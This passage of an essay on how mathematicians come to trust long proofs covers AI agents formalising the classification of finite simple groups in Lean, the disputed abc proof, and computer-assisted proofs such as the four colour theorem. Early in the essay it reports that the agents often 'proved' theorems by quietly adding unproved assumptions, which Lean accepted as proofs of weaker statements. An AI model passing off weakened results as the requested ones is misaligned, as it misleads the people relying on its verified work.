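Less than two months after that article, Axiom announced one. Its staff divided the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 tasks, and on 2 October they started the first AI agents on them. Dozens of agents broke theorems into smaller pieces, searched for existing results, wrote Lean and reviewed each other's output. They finished in 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines, some of them built on the Tsinghua team's work. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues say in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they followed the first-generation proof, and they list 715 papers and books as sources.

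Early on, agents often proved a theorem only after adding an unproved assumption. Lean accepted these proofs because they were valid proofs of weaker statements, and Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that depended on them. The final theorem has no such assumptions. But so far, only Axiom's team has checked whether the formal definitions match the intended ones.

Most of the problems the agents found in the published arguments were minor, such as typographical errors, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses. Axiom considered 34 deviations from the published record noteworthy. One was in Aschbacher and Smith's work on quasithin groups, where a lemma stated that two quantities are always equal. The agents found that for the group SL₂(5), one quantity is 1, but the equation requires it to be 2. Replacing the equality with an inequality makes the lemma true, but a later step had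 used the equality, so the team had to extend an earlier part of the argument to cover the affected cases.

The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Let *O*(*G*) be the largest normal subgroup of *G* with an odd number of elements, and let *C*(*t*) be the centralizer of an involution *t*. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) defines *G* as unbalanced if *O*(*C*(*t*)) is not contained in *O*(*G*) for at least one *t*. The theorem classifies unbalanced groups, and group theorists use it to identify a group from the structure of its centralizers.

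In his 1986 proof, John Walter assumed that a certain operation on groups in a particular family always leads to groups in the same family. The agents found a counterexample in PSL₂(49), a group of 2 × 2 matrices with entries from a number system of 49 elements. Raising every entry to the seventh power is a symmetry of this group. It is an involution, meaning that doing it twice changes nothing, because *x*⁴⁹ = *x* in that number system. The matrices it leaves fixed include a smaller simple group that is not in Walter's family, PSL₂(7), whose entries come from a number system of seven elements.

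The counterexample refuted a step in the proof, not the theorem. Axiom consulted Lyons and Solomon, and an idea from Solomon's 1976 work suggested another route. The agents then proved a new result, which Axiom called "Preservation of simple tops", and used it to complete the argument. After the formalisation, Axiom's mathematicians found a shorter route that used first-generation methods and did not need the new result.

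### Was the earlier confidence justified?

The theorem was true, as mathematicians believed, but they misjudged the state of its proof, badly so in 1983. Walter's mistake lasted 40 years, and using the Unbalanced Group Theorem could not have exposed it because that theorem is true.

Still, the number of errors is surprisingly low. Even if all 34 were in different articles, they would affect less than 7% of the roughly 500 that make up the proof. By Lamport's count, Bergman found serious errors in a third of the papers he reviewed for *Mathematical Reviews*. The comparison is rough, because the two counts use different standards and because an agent that found its own proof of a step may not have noticed an error in the published one. But it suggests that group theorists wrote or checked this work more carefully than mathematicians write or check an average paper.

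Mathematicians who trusted the classification of finite simple groups had never claimed that its proof was free of mistakes. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) cites Aschbacher's view that nobody can write a very long and complicated argument without mistakes. He and others trusted the classification because they expected experts could repair almost any single mistake.

### Robust plans and false results

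In *Accepted proofs*, the number theorist Granville (2023) argues that mathematicians reason this way everywhere. They care most about the plan of a proof, meaning which ideas it combines and in what order. If the plan is robust, they expect a small change to fix any mistake in the details. Experts therefore accept proofs without fully checking the details, on the grounds that "not much can go wrong with well-used technical tools". Granville compares cases where this worked with cases where the accepted result was fundamentally wrong.

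In 2003 Dan Goldston and Cem Yıldırım announced a proof that gaps between consecutive primes are infinitely often smaller than any given fraction of the average gap. At the time, nobody could prove this even for a tenth of the average. They wrote out the new part of the argument in detail but only sketched some technical lemmas, which resembled known results. Experts believed the lemmas, and some praised the breakthrough to the press. Granville and Kannan Soundararajan then pushed the method further and derived that infinitely many gaps are at most 16, which seemed too good to be true. They traced the error to one of the sketched lemmas and found a counterexample to it. Goldston and Yıldırım later found a correct version of the argument with János Pintz, which led to the theorem that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 246.

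Granville's other example of a successful repair is Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Number theorists believed Wiles in 1993 before seeing a manuscript, because he had a strong record and each step of his plan looked feasible. When one part failed, he changed it dramatically but kept the overall plan.

In the early 2000s, Daniel Biss published papers on homotopy theory in the *Annals of Mathematics* and other leading journals. His main result seemed plausible to experts, but a mistake in Proposition 4.5 of the *Annals* paper invalidated it, and his other papers contained similar mistakes. Specialists also accepted the main result of the 1989 paper by Voevodsky and Kapranov, which was false.

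The distinction is clear in hindsight but much harder to apply in advance. Experts found both Biss's result and Wiles's plan feasible, so that impression can't have separated the two. Several routes to the same conclusion are better evidence of robustness. The Unbalanced Group Theorem has good evidence of this kind, since Axiom found two ways around Walter's mistake, but nobody had a reason to look for them until they knew about the mistake.

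An entire field can be wrong about what is robust. From the 1880s to the 1930s, the Italian school of algebraic geometry proved deep theorems about curves and surfaces on foundations that later mathematicians judged unsound. Some of its accepted results were false, including one by Francesco Severi about finite collections of points on a surface. Roughly, two collections are equivalent if one can be moved into the other through a family of collections described by a single parameter. Severi held that finitely many parameters are enough to describe all the equivalence classes. David Mumford showed in the late 1960s that no finite number is enough for any surface with positive geometric genus, a condition that very many surfaces meet.

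Fukui describes how Oscar Zariski and André Weil rebuilt algebraic geometry on commutative algebra. Many of the Italian school's results survived, so in that sense the Italians' plans were robust too. But the Italian geometers could not tell which results would survive, because they judged one another's arguments by the same intuitions that had produced the mistakes.

### How many errors can a theorem survive?

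A simple calculation shows how much the argument from repairability demands. Suppose a proof contains *n* errors, each of which is repairable with probability *r*, independently of the others. If the theorem survives only when all of them are repairable, it survives with probability *r*ⁿ. For 150 errors:

- if *r* = 0.999, the probability is 0.999¹⁵⁰, or about 0.86
- if *r* = 0.99, it is 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 0.22

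So knowing that nearly every error is repairable isn't enough. Being 99% sure of the theorem requires *r* to be about 0.99993, which means that only one error in 15,000 is fatal. No track record could establish that figure. Even repairing 34 errors out of 34 would hardly help, because that would happen with probability 0.97 if *r* = 0.999 and 0.71 if *r* = 0.99.

But errors in a proof like this are probably not independent. The same people wrote many of the papers, using the same methods, and a mistake in a widely cited lemma affects every argument that uses it. The cases of the classification are also connected, because each relies on the assumption that all smaller simple groups are on the list. If the quasithin case had turned up a new group, group theorists would have had to recheck the other cases to see whether larger missing groups could contain it.

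Dependence between errors can make the theorem safer than the formula suggests. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a field's methods are sound, in which case every error is repairable, and a 10% chance that they are unsound, in which case each error is repairable with probability 0.9. The average probability of repair is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, as in the second case above. But the theorem now survives with probability about 0.90 instead of 0.22, because fatal errors are confined to the case where the methods are unsound.

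In this model, almost everything depends on whether the field's methods are sound, and the number of errors hardly matters. The people who use those methods may be poorly placed to judge their soundness, which was the Italian school's problem. Group theorists had some protection from it because their arguments made precise claims about specific groups that others could test by calculation.

### Can a group know what none of its members has checked?

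Remmert and Waldecker, in *Big mathematics*, treat the classification as a chance to study the roles of trust and consensus in a project that spanned generations and countries. It also raises a question for philosophers. In 2005, after the quasithin case was finished, who knew that the classification was true? One answer is that the community of group theorists did, even though no single member did. The argument has four premises:

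1. By 2005 the classification was part of mathematical knowledge.
2. To know a theorem on the basis of its proof, the knower must have checked the proof.
3. No individual had checked the whole proof.
4. Group theorists had checked all of it between them.

It follows that the knowledge belonged to the group.

The main objection is that checking every part of a proof is not the same as checking the whole. Granville doubts that a reader must hold an entire proof in mind at once, as long as they have at some time felt confident of each part "and of how the different parts join together". When many people divide the work, each can be confident of one part while nobody is responsible for how the parts fit together. One author may drop a hypothesis that another needs, and both papers will look fine to their own referees. In 1983 an entire part was missing, and the community as a whole did not notice.

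A defender could reply that specialists did understand, at least in outline, how the parts fit together, and that by 2005 they had found the missing part. But premise 4 was still not quite true, because whoever had checked Walter's proof had accepted a false step. The defender would have to say that a group can know a theorem through a proof with mistakes in it, if its members could repair them.

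One could also reject the second premise. Perhaps each group theorist knew the classification by testimony, having checked some parts and trusted colleagues about the rest. Then we need not suppose that the group knew more than its members. But the difficulty remains, because no colleague had checked the whole proof, so each person's trust still depended on a division of labour that nobody had fully inspected.

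If the group's confidence was reasonable because its members could repair mistakes, then part of its knowledge was in their heads and not in the 15,000 pages. When Axiom needed help with Walter's argument in 2026, it could still ask Lyons and Solomon, who had worked on the original proof. A later generation would have had to work from the papers alone.

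## The abc conjecture and other disputed proofs

Group theorists trusted the classification of finite simple groups for two decades while part of its proof was missing. By contrast, number theorists as a community do not accept Shinichi Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture, although he posted a complete text in 2012 and a journal published it in 2021. The dispute is about one step in the third of his four papers, between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12.

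### What the conjecture says

The abc conjecture concerns positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* that have no common factor and satisfy *a* + *b* = *c*. It compares *c* with *d*, the product of the distinct primes that divide *abc*. For 1 + 8 = 9, the product *abc* is 72, or 2³ × 3², so *d* = 2 × 3 = 6. Here *c* is larger than *d*, which is unusual. More often *c* is smaller, as in 3 + 5 = 8, where *d* is 30. For *c* to exceed *d*, the three numbers must have many repeated prime factors, as 8 and 9 do.

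Even so, *c* exceeds *d* in infinitely many triples. In 1 + (9ⁿ − 1) = 9ⁿ, the number 9ⁿ − 1 is a multiple of 8, and *d* counts the prime 2 only once. So *d* is at most 3 × (9ⁿ − 1)/4, which is less than 9ⁿ. The conjecture therefore concerns triples in which *c* exceeds *d* by a definite margin. O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, states it this way: for every ε > 0, only finitely many triples satisfy *c* > *d*¹⁺ᵋ. The triple 1 + 8 = 9 satisfies this for ε = 0.22, because 6 to the power 1.22 is about 8.9, but not for ε = 0.23.

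The conjecture is powerful enough to show, in a short calculation, that Fermat's Last Theorem has at most finitely many counterexamples with *n* ≥ 4. Suppose *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ for positive whole numbers with no common factor and *n* ≥ 4. The primes dividing *x*ⁿ*y*ⁿ*z*ⁿ are those dividing *xyz*, so *d* is at most *xyz*, which is less than *z*³. With ε = 0.3, *d*¹⁺ᵋ is less than *z* to the power 3.9, and so less than *z*ⁿ. Every such counterexample is therefore one of the finitely many exceptional triples the conjecture allows. The conjecture dates from 1985, and Dorian Goldfeld called it "the most important unsolved problem in Diophantine analysis", the study of whole-number and fractional solutions to equations.

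### From the preprints to the journal

Mochizuki works at the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences (RIMS) in Kyoto. His four papers set out what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT. The interim report of Project LANA (2026), a group trying to check the argument in Lean, describes their reception. The papers were long, full of new terminology and dependent on a vast body of his earlier work. Colleagues such as Go Yamashita, Yuichiro Hoshi and Mohamed Saidi ran seminars and wrote surveys, and from 2015 international workshops took place in Kyoto, Beijing and Oxford. Supporters warned newcomers against relying on their existing intuitions. Many outside experts could not tell which points they had to check to be sure of the whole argument.

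In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and Hoshi. Scholze and Stix then published a report saying that the derivation of Corollary 3.12 had a serious gap that no small modification could repair. Mochizuki replied that the two had simplified the theory in ways it does not allow. Both sides have kept to these positions.

The journal that accepted the papers in 2020 belongs to Mochizuki's institute, and he is its chief editor. According to Fukui, a special committee led by Masaki Kashiwara and Akio Tamagawa made the decision without him. That dealt with the most obvious conflict of interest but did not answer the objection to the proof. *Latest on abc* quotes Scholze as telling *Nature*, "My judgment has not changed in any way". A favourable referee's report normally raises confidence in a paper because readers know nothing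 more specific about its proof. Here, two experts had named the step they doubted, and the critics found no answer to them in the published version.

In 2023 Nobuo Kawakami offered a million dollars for a peer-reviewed paper demonstrating an essential defect in IUT. The offer puts the burden of proof on the critics, who may be unable to meet it even if they are right. Showing that a step is false requires a counterexample or a contradiction, and critics may find neither if the step merely lacks an argument.

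### What the two sides disagree about

In *On the Formalization of IUT*, Mochizuki (2026) describes a toy version of his construction. It uses two copies of the positive whole numbers and matches each number *x* in the right copy with *x*ᴺ in the left copy, where *N* is at least 2. If *N* = 2, then 3 on the right matches 9 on the left, and 5 matches 25. The matching preserves multiplication, because 3 × 5 = 15 on the right and 9 × 25 = 225 = 15² on the left. It does not preserve addition, because 3 + 5 = 8 on the right, which matches 64, but 9 + 25 = 34 on the left.

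Let *h* be the logarithm of *x*, as a measure of its size. The number that *x* matches has size *Nh*. Now suppose someone could show that passing between the copies changes the size by no more than a small error *e*. Then

*Nh* ≤ *h* + *e*, and so *h* ≤ *e*/(*N* − 1).

The size of *x* could not exceed a fixed bound. That is absurd for ordinary whole numbers, which can be as large as we like, but IUT works with the height of an elliptic curve, a measure of the curve's complexity. Mathematicians can build such a curve from *a*, *b* and *c*, and a strong enough bound on its height, in terms of the primes that divide *abc*, implies the abc conjecture. Mochizuki describes the essential content of his theory as the claim that this height equals *N* times itself, up to a small discrepancy.

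He gives an elementary example of how two incompatible kinds of addition can be brought together. Cubing does not respect addition, since (*x* + *y*)³ equals *x*³ + *y*³ plus an extra term, 3*xy*(*x* + *y*). But the extra term is always a multiple of 3, so if we ignore multiples of 3, cubing respects both addition and multiplication. IUT is supposed to do something similar on a much larger scale. An algorithm uses only what the two copies share to place both in a common container. This introduces some blurring, which Mochizuki calls indeterminacies.

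Scholze and Stix examined how the theory compares sizes. Each copy has its own number line for measuring size, and they identified these lines with one another. They found that a number carried around a loop of identifications comes back multiplied by a factor. In the toy version, one unit of size on the right equals *N* units on the left, so the size *Nh* on the left and the size *h* on the right are the same quantity. In common units, the inequality becomes *h* ≤ *h* + *e*, which is true of every number and so puts no bound on *h*. If we leave out the conversion, we get the useful inequality but no longer have a justification for it.

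Mochizuki answers that identifying the copies removes what makes the theory work. In his view, one has to keep them apart, label them, and compare them only through the structure they share. *ABC is Still a Conjecture* quotes his complaint that the only justification he could find for identifying them was "I don't see why not". He has a point, because showing that a simplified argument fails does not show that the original fails. But keeping the copies apart does not prove the inequality either. The proof ends by comparing two real numbers, and Mochizuki has to explain why that comparison is legitimate.

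Kirti Joshi of the University of Arizona agrees with parts of both positions. He thinks that arithmetic comes in many distinct versions, as Mochizuki's theory requires, but he also sees a gap in Mochizuki's work. He thinks a theorem it relies on gives no quantitative way to exhibit these versions or establish their properties. He has developed a theory of "arithmetic Teichmüller spaces" to supply them, and says that it includes IUT as a special case. His work has also drawn criticism, and Project LANA lists it among several reformulations that had not produced a consensus by the autumn of 2025. If Joshi is right about the gap, his theory may offer a different proof, but it does not show that the proof the journal published was correct.

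### The attempt to check it in Lean

Fumiharu Kato began preparing Project LANA in the autumn of 2023. He recruited Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, who had led the Lean check of Scholze's theorem, and the number theorist Kiran Kedlaya. In December 2024 he asked Hoshi, who had taken part in the 2018 discussions on Mochizuki's side, to become an active member. The group therefore had both experience of formalisation and inside knowledge of the theory, and it tried to stay neutral.

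In February 2025, at their first intensive meeting, the members ran into an obstacle they came to call the "wall". Because of the blurring, Mochizuki's algorithm returns a range of possible outputs. If the object he started from, the "*q*-pilot", is one of them, then its size cannot exceed that of any region containing them all, and the inequality in Corollary 3.12 follows. But the group could not find an argument that the *q*-pilot is one of the outputs in the required sense. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) adds that the original papers do not clearly explain why two calculations of the *q*-pilot's size are "tautologically equivalent".

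After four more meetings, the group had reduced the problem to whether a particular diagram commutes, meaning that two routes through it give the same result. In July 2026, the group reported that it had no proof of this. It also declined to give a verdict on IUT, because its members could not tell whether the argument had a gap or they had not understood it deeply enough.

Readers have disagreed about how far this confirms the 2018 report. Woit (2026), who calls his opinion non-expert, concluded in *Various and Sundry* that LANA had found a gap exactly where Scholze and Stix said there was one, and that the journal's refereeing had failed. Wolfgang Keller, a commenter on his blog, replied with passages from the LANA report. LANA agrees that the diagram Scholze and Stix drew does not commute, and that correcting it would take a factor on the order of ℓ², where ℓ is a prime number chosen at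 the start of the construction. It also agrees that this factor would make the inequality too weak to prove abc. But it does not think Mochizuki's intended argument uses that diagram. LANA reads him as comparing sizes within one copy, and considers the condition he needs "not manifestly false".

Scholze and Stix claimed that the papers do not prove Corollary 3.12 and, more strongly, that no small change could repair the proof. LANA's work supports the first claim, since a group that included one of Mochizuki's collaborators spent well over a year on the step and could not write out a proof. The work gives some reason to doubt the second claim, but the first is enough to justify not accepting the proof.

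Mochizuki has taken up Lean too. He discussed it in October 2025, in his *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)*, and in April 2026 he published a plan with five stages:

1. Derive Corollary 3.12 from Theorem 3.11.
2. Prove Theorem 3.11, taking the first two papers for granted.
3. Formalise the first two papers, taking earlier results for granted.
4. Formalise those earlier results, which date from 1995 to 2015.
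5. Do the numerical work that leads to explicit bounds.

His group was then early in the first stage. He considers the logic of the theory simple, so he values Lean mainly as a precise record that others cannot misread. He wrote that the code already recorded the logic of the final portion "in a nonnegatable fashion". The LANA group says that the code it discussed with him still contains many black boxes, components whose contents nobody has filled in. Both statements can be true, because Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from an assumption even when the whole dispute is about the assumption, as Fukui learned from his magic squares.

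If all five stages succeeded, ending in a formal statement of the abc conjecture with no extra assumptions, they would settle the conjecture. They would also show that Mochizuki's strategy works, though not necessarily that the published argument was sound. If only the first stage succeeded, critics could still ask whether the formal version of Theorem 3.11 is stronger than what the papers prove, and the dispute would move to the second stage.

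A stalled attempt settles very little, because outsiders can't tell a missing argument from one that nobody has managed to understand. To refute the step, someone would have to prove that the diagram does not commute. Axiom's agents did the equivalent for Walter's step in the classification. Even if the step were refuted, the abc conjecture itself could still be true.

The abc conjecture may soon have a proof from another source. On 7 December 2026 Levent Alpöge announced that he and a colleague, working with Claude, had proved it and a long list of other results in number theory. Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) reports that he had released only the statements in Lean, with the placeholder `sorry` in place of every proof. The mathematician Daniel Litt expected the proofs to follow shortly. Until they do, nobody outside the project can check them. A machine-checked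 proof would establish the conjecture, but Corollary 3.12 would remain as doubtful as before unless the new proof also supplied its missing step.

### Perelman's preprints and Masullo's draft

Mochizuki's supporters could point out that difficult proofs take time, and that Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture was also hard to read. The conjecture says that any finite three-dimensional space without edges, in which every loop can shrink to a point, is topologically a three-dimensional sphere. Perelman's three preprints, which he never sent to a journal, were terse. Three teams worked separately to fill in the steps he had left out. Bruce Kleiner and John Lott wrote one detailed account, John Morgan and Gang Tian wrote another, and Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu wrote a third, which took up 328 journal pages in 2006.

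Perelman had advantages that Mochizuki lacked. He built on Richard Hamilton's work on Ricci flow, a process that gradually smooths the shape of a space. Other geometers already knew this work well, so they could see early on what Perelman had added. According to a 2019 essay in Inference, experts recognised the novelty of Perelman's ideas before anyone had vetted the proof, as they had with Wiles's first, flawed proof, but not with the abc proof. Early recognition shows that a proof is worth reading and persuades people to check it, but Wiles's case shows that the proof can still be wrong. Perelman's readers were able to supply the steps they found missing, whereas LANA's members could not supply the step they knew they needed.

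Alessandro Masullo's manuscript was under scrutiny for a much shorter time. It is a 940-page draft proof, written without AI, of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the claim about zeros to a family of functions related to the zeta function. Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, had been reading it for months. His colleague Ravi Vakil had planned to post it a year later, but put it online on 20 November 2026, the day Alpöge released his own proof. According to Torres, Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had reported problems found with the help of different AI models.

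A reported problem does not yet refute a proof, because it may be repairable, as the one in Wiles's manuscript was. Still, the speed is remarkable compared with the two months Katz spent on one part of Wiles's proof. A suspected error is also much easier to confirm than to find, because the reader only has to examine that one place. If the same models had found nothing, that would have been much weaker evidence, since they might have missed errors.

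The generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, because Alpöge's machine-checked proof covers it. That doesn't show that Masullo's argument is correct, because an argument for a true statement can still contain an invalid step.

### Does acceptance depend on reconstruction?

These cases suggest that mathematicians accept a claimed proof only when independent experts can reconstruct it, which means writing it out in their own way and supplying the missing steps without taking the author's word for any of them. Independent experts have done this for Perelman's proof but not for Mochizuki's.

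The principle is too strong as a description of what mathematicians do. They accepted the classification of finite simple groups in 1983, when nobody could have reconstructed the quasithin case. Specialists accepted the main result of Voevodsky and Kapranov's paper for years, though it was false and so had no valid proof to reconstruct. For an ordinary paper, the author's good reputation and familiar methods are often enough.

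A narrower principle fits better. Once a competent critic has challenged a specific step, a written proof keeps or gains acceptance only if independent experts can reconstruct that step. When Katz could not follow part of Wiles's argument, number theorists waited for the repair. Specialists stopped using Voevodsky and Kapranov's result after Simpson challenged it, even though they had no specific step to doubt. Critics challenged a step in Mochizuki's argument in 2018, and independent experts have not reconstructed it.

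Whether the proof has independent support depends on who counts as independent. Several mathematicians around Mochizuki say they understand the proof, and their closeness to him is no reason to dismiss what they say. Hoshi's membership of LANA allowed a better test: whether someone who understands the step can get others to see why it holds. By the group's own account, this has not happened so far.

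The main objection to the principle is that specialists may refuse to take the time to study a proof, so a correct one could go unaccepted for non-mathematical reasons. Mochizuki describes a vicious cycle in which people will not study his papers seriously until they are confident that the theory is correct, and cannot become confident without studying them. Woit's account partly supports this complaint. He says he has stopped asking experts about the proof, largely because they told him long ago that it was a waste of time.

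O'Neil replied in November 2012, three months after the papers appeared, that anyone who claims a proof is responsible for convincing other mathematicians, who have no duty to try to understand it. This seems right as a default, since the author knows the argument best and readers have other work to do. But it is harsh on someone who has a correct proof and is unknown or bad at explaining it.

A simpler reply in Mochizuki's case is that people did invest the time. They attended workshops in three cities, Scholze and Stix travelled to Kyoto, and LANA spent more than a year on a single implication. The objection has more force for unknown authors. If no one ever reads their work, the lack of a reconstruction is no evidence that it is wrong. But specialists would still have no good reason to rely on it, so the principle still holds as a rule about what to accept, as long as no one treats an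 unread proof as refuted.

A first reading is also getting easier. Masullo's readers found problems in 940 pages within hours, and an author whom no expert will read can now try to formalise the argument, as Fukui did. Reconstructing a proof still takes longer. An AI model that reports no errors in a disputed proof has not supplied the missing step, and critics of the proof of Corollary 3.12 have been asking for that step since 2018.

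## Proofs that depend on computer calculation

The four colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries sharing a border have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved it in 1976, leaving most of the steps to a computer. Specialists understood every kind of step in the proof, but there were far too many for anyone to check by hand. Mochizuki's proof raises a different problem, because its critics cannot follow one of its steps.

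### How the 1976 proof works

Suppose that some map needs five colours, and choose one with as few countries as possible. Every map with fewer countries then needs at most four. We can also assume that no more than three countries meet at any point. Appel and Haken ruled out such a map by finding a list of small arrangements of countries, called configurations, with two properties:

- The list is unavoidable, meaning that every map of this kind contains at least one configuration on it.
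- Each configuration is reducible, meaning that a smallest map needing five colours cannot contain it.

Appel and Haken used discharging, a method Heinrich Heesch had invented, to show that a list is unavoidable. They give a simple example in their own account. They call a country with five neighbours a pentagon, one with six a hexagon, and so on, and give each country with *k* neighbours a charge of 6 − *k*. A formula of Euler's implies that the charges on the whole map add up to 12. Alfred Kempe's flawed proof of 1879 dealt correctly with countries that have fewer than five neighbours, so we can assume there are none. Then only pentagons have a positive charge, which is 1.

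Suppose that no pentagon borders another pentagon or a hexagon, and move 1/5 of a unit of charge from every pentagon to each neighbour that has seven or more sides. Every pentagon then loses its whole charge and ends at 0, and hexagons stay at 0. A heptagon starts at −1, so it becomes positive only if at least six of its neighbours are pentagons, but then two of those pentagons would border each other. An octagon starts at −2 and gains at most 8/5, and larger countries are even further from becoming positive. So no country has a positive charge, although the total is still 12. This contradiction shows that every such map contains a pentagon next to a pentagon or a hexagon.

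Those two pairs form an unavoidable set, but neither is reducible, so Appel and Haken needed larger configurations and more complicated rules for moving charge.

Wilson's *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* illustrates reducibility with a diamond of four pentagons that George Birkhoff studied in 1913. A ring of six countries surrounds the diamond. If we remove the diamond from a smallest map that needs five colours, we can colour the rest with four. There are essentially 31 ways to colour the ring. In 16 of them, we can colour the diamond directly. In the other 15, we can colour it after using Kempe's method of swapping two colours in part of the map. Either way, four colours are enough for the whole map, so a smallest map that needs five cannot contain the diamond.

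A person can check 31 colourings, but a ring of 14 countries has 199,291, and the proof needed rings of that size. Appel and Haken estimated that checking the computer's output by hand for one of the harder configurations would take five years of full-time work. Their July 1976 preprint listed 1,936 configurations. The published version had 1,482, because they removed repeats and configurations that contained smaller ones. The calculations took 1,200 hours of computer time. Appel and Haken proved unavoidability by hand, using 487 rules for moving charge and examining about 10,000 cases.

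### Errors in the part done by hand

Many mathematicians were uneasy about the use of a computer. When Haken presented the proof in Toronto in August 1976, the audience applauded politely, and some suggested, or hoped, that the printouts contained an error. But the errors people found were mostly in the part done by hand. Before the announcement, Appel's daughter Laurel went through 700 pages of that part and found about 800 mistakes, most of them typographical. The journal's referees checked it from the authors' notes, and checked the reducibility calculations with an independent program.

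In 1981 Ulrich Schmidt, a German engineering student, reported that he had checked about 40% of the unavoidability argument and found a significant error, which Haken took two weeks to correct. Appel and Haken published a book in 1989 that corrected this and several smaller errors.

But nobody had independently checked the whole argument. Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to check it, gave up after a week, and spent a year finding their own proof, which they published in 1997. It has 633 configurations and 32 rules for moving charge. They used a computer for both parts because they thought it would check so many cases more reliably than people would.

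Haken had never worried much about individual errors. If a configuration turned out not to be reducible, he could replace it with others, so he thought he and Appel effectively had thousands of proofs. Granville says mathematicians look for this kind of robustness in a proof, and here there is good evidence for it. The 1997 team found a quite different list that works. John Steinberger found another in *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009), with 2,832 configurations that all pass a simpler test of reducibility.

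### The formal proof of 2005

The 1997 proof still depended on programs that nobody had proved correct. The French computer scientist Georges Gonthier points out in *Formal Proof* that running a program several times is weak evidence that it is correct, because the most common cause of "computer" error is a mistake by the programmer. In 2000 he helped to produce a formal proof that part of the 1997 code met its specification. To show that the specification itself was correct, he had to formalise the whole proof of the theorem. He finished in 2005, using the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq.

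Gonthier avoided writing out an argument for every case by defining a program inside Coq that tests whether a configuration is reducible, and proving a lemma that whenever the program returns "true", the configuration is reducible. Coq then ran the program on each of the 633 configurations. The largest involve about 20 million cases each, but nobody has to read the cases or trust the programmer, because the lemma guarantees that any "true" result is correct.

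The formal proof has about 60,000 lines. Gonthier writes in *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem* that a reader who wants to know what it proves needs to read only about 30 lines that define maps and colourings and about 200 that define the real numbers. The code is still available in rocq-community's *The Four Color Theorem*, so anyone can run the check again.

### Tymoczko's argument and three replies

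In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting Appel and Haken's result changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. His argument depends on whether a proof is surveyable, meaning that one person can read and check it from start to finish:

1. A proof in the traditional sense must be surveyable.
2. The proof of the four colour theorem is not surveyable, because the reducibility calculations are too long.
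3. Mathematicians therefore rely on evidence about a computer and its program, which is empirical evidence, like the evidence for a result in physics.
4. No earlier theorem rested on evidence of this kind.
5. Mathematicians accept the four colour theorem as proven.

Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians had admitted empirical evidence into mathematics and thereby adopted a new concept of proof. His second premise is hard to dispute, and it applies equally to the formal proof. His critics rejected other premises.

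Paul Teller rejected the first. He argued in 1980 that people need a proof to be surveyable in order to check it, but that being surveyable is not part of what makes it a proof. A computer gives them another way to check. The classification of finite simple groups supports him, since mathematicians later accepted it although nobody had read the whole proof. But Teller's argument does not establish how well a computer checks.

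In the same year, Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker rejected the fourth premise. Many traditional proofs include calculations, and someone who multiplies two ten-digit numbers on paper relies on not having made a mistake. In their analysis, anyone who uses a calculation, whether a person or a machine did it, has to believe four things: that the method is sound, that the instructions implement the method, that the person or machine followed the instructions, and that the reported result is the one obtained.

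Tymoczko could answer that a reader can redo the multiplication but not the reducibility test. But redoing the multiplication only adds evidence of the same kind. Detlefsen and Luker seem to be right that the difference is one of degree, so what matters is the strength of the evidence.

Tyler Burge rejected the third premise in 1998. We use our eyes to read a proof, but what we see is not part of our justification for believing the theorem. Burge argued that the same can be true when we read a computer's output. He held that we are entitled to accept what an apparently rational source presents as true unless we have a reason to doubt it, and that this entitlement does not rest on empirical evidence. This in effect extends the anti-reductionist view of testimony to machines, and it has the same weakness. New programs usually contain mistakes, which gives us a reason to doubt their output,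 so we need evidence about the program.

### The Kepler conjecture

The twelve referees of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture had to decide how strong such evidence was. In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the familiar pyramid of cannonballs. That arrangement fills a fraction π/√18 of space, or about 74%. Hales and his student Sam Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. Like the proof of the four colour theorem, it reduces all possible counterexamples to a finite list and rules them out one at a time:

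1. Divide space into cells in a way that depends on the arrangement. This reduces the conjecture to a question about one ball and the balls close to it.
2. Describe how the nearby balls are arranged by a graph, a network of points and lines drawn in the plane. A counterexample would have to produce a graph that satisfies a long list of conditions. A computer lists all such graphs, which Hales called "tame".
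3. For each tame graph, show by computer that no actual arrangement of balls fits it.

The argument also uses about a thousand inequalities, most of them in up to six variables. A computer cannot test an inequality at every point, and it rounds the numbers it calculates with. Hales and Ferguson therefore used interval arithmetic, which produces a range that is certain to contain the true value. For example, suppose we want to show that *x* − arctan *x* is positive whenever *x* is between 1 and 2. Arctan *x* then lies between about 0.78 and 1.11, so the difference lies between −0.11 and 1.22. This range includes negative numbers, so it doesn't prove the inequality. A better method starts from the value at the midpoint, about 0.517, and bounds how far the function can differ from it. This gives a range from 0.108 to 0.927, so the function is positive. If the range is still too wide to prove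 an inequality, the program divides the region into smaller pieces and tries again.

According to Fukui, Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture consisted of some 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computation. Hales submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*. He had reason to want a quick decision, because an earlier claimed proof had led to a bitter dispute. But Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that the review dragged on for years until the referees were exhausted and quit. They reportedly said they were 99% certain of the proof but could not check all the computations. The *Annals* published the main paper in 2005 with that limit acknowledged, and the full proof appeared elsewhere in 2006. The editors also issued a policy that, for computer-assisted proofs, they would examine how authors had guarded against errors in the computer part, but that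 this part "may not be checked line-by-line".

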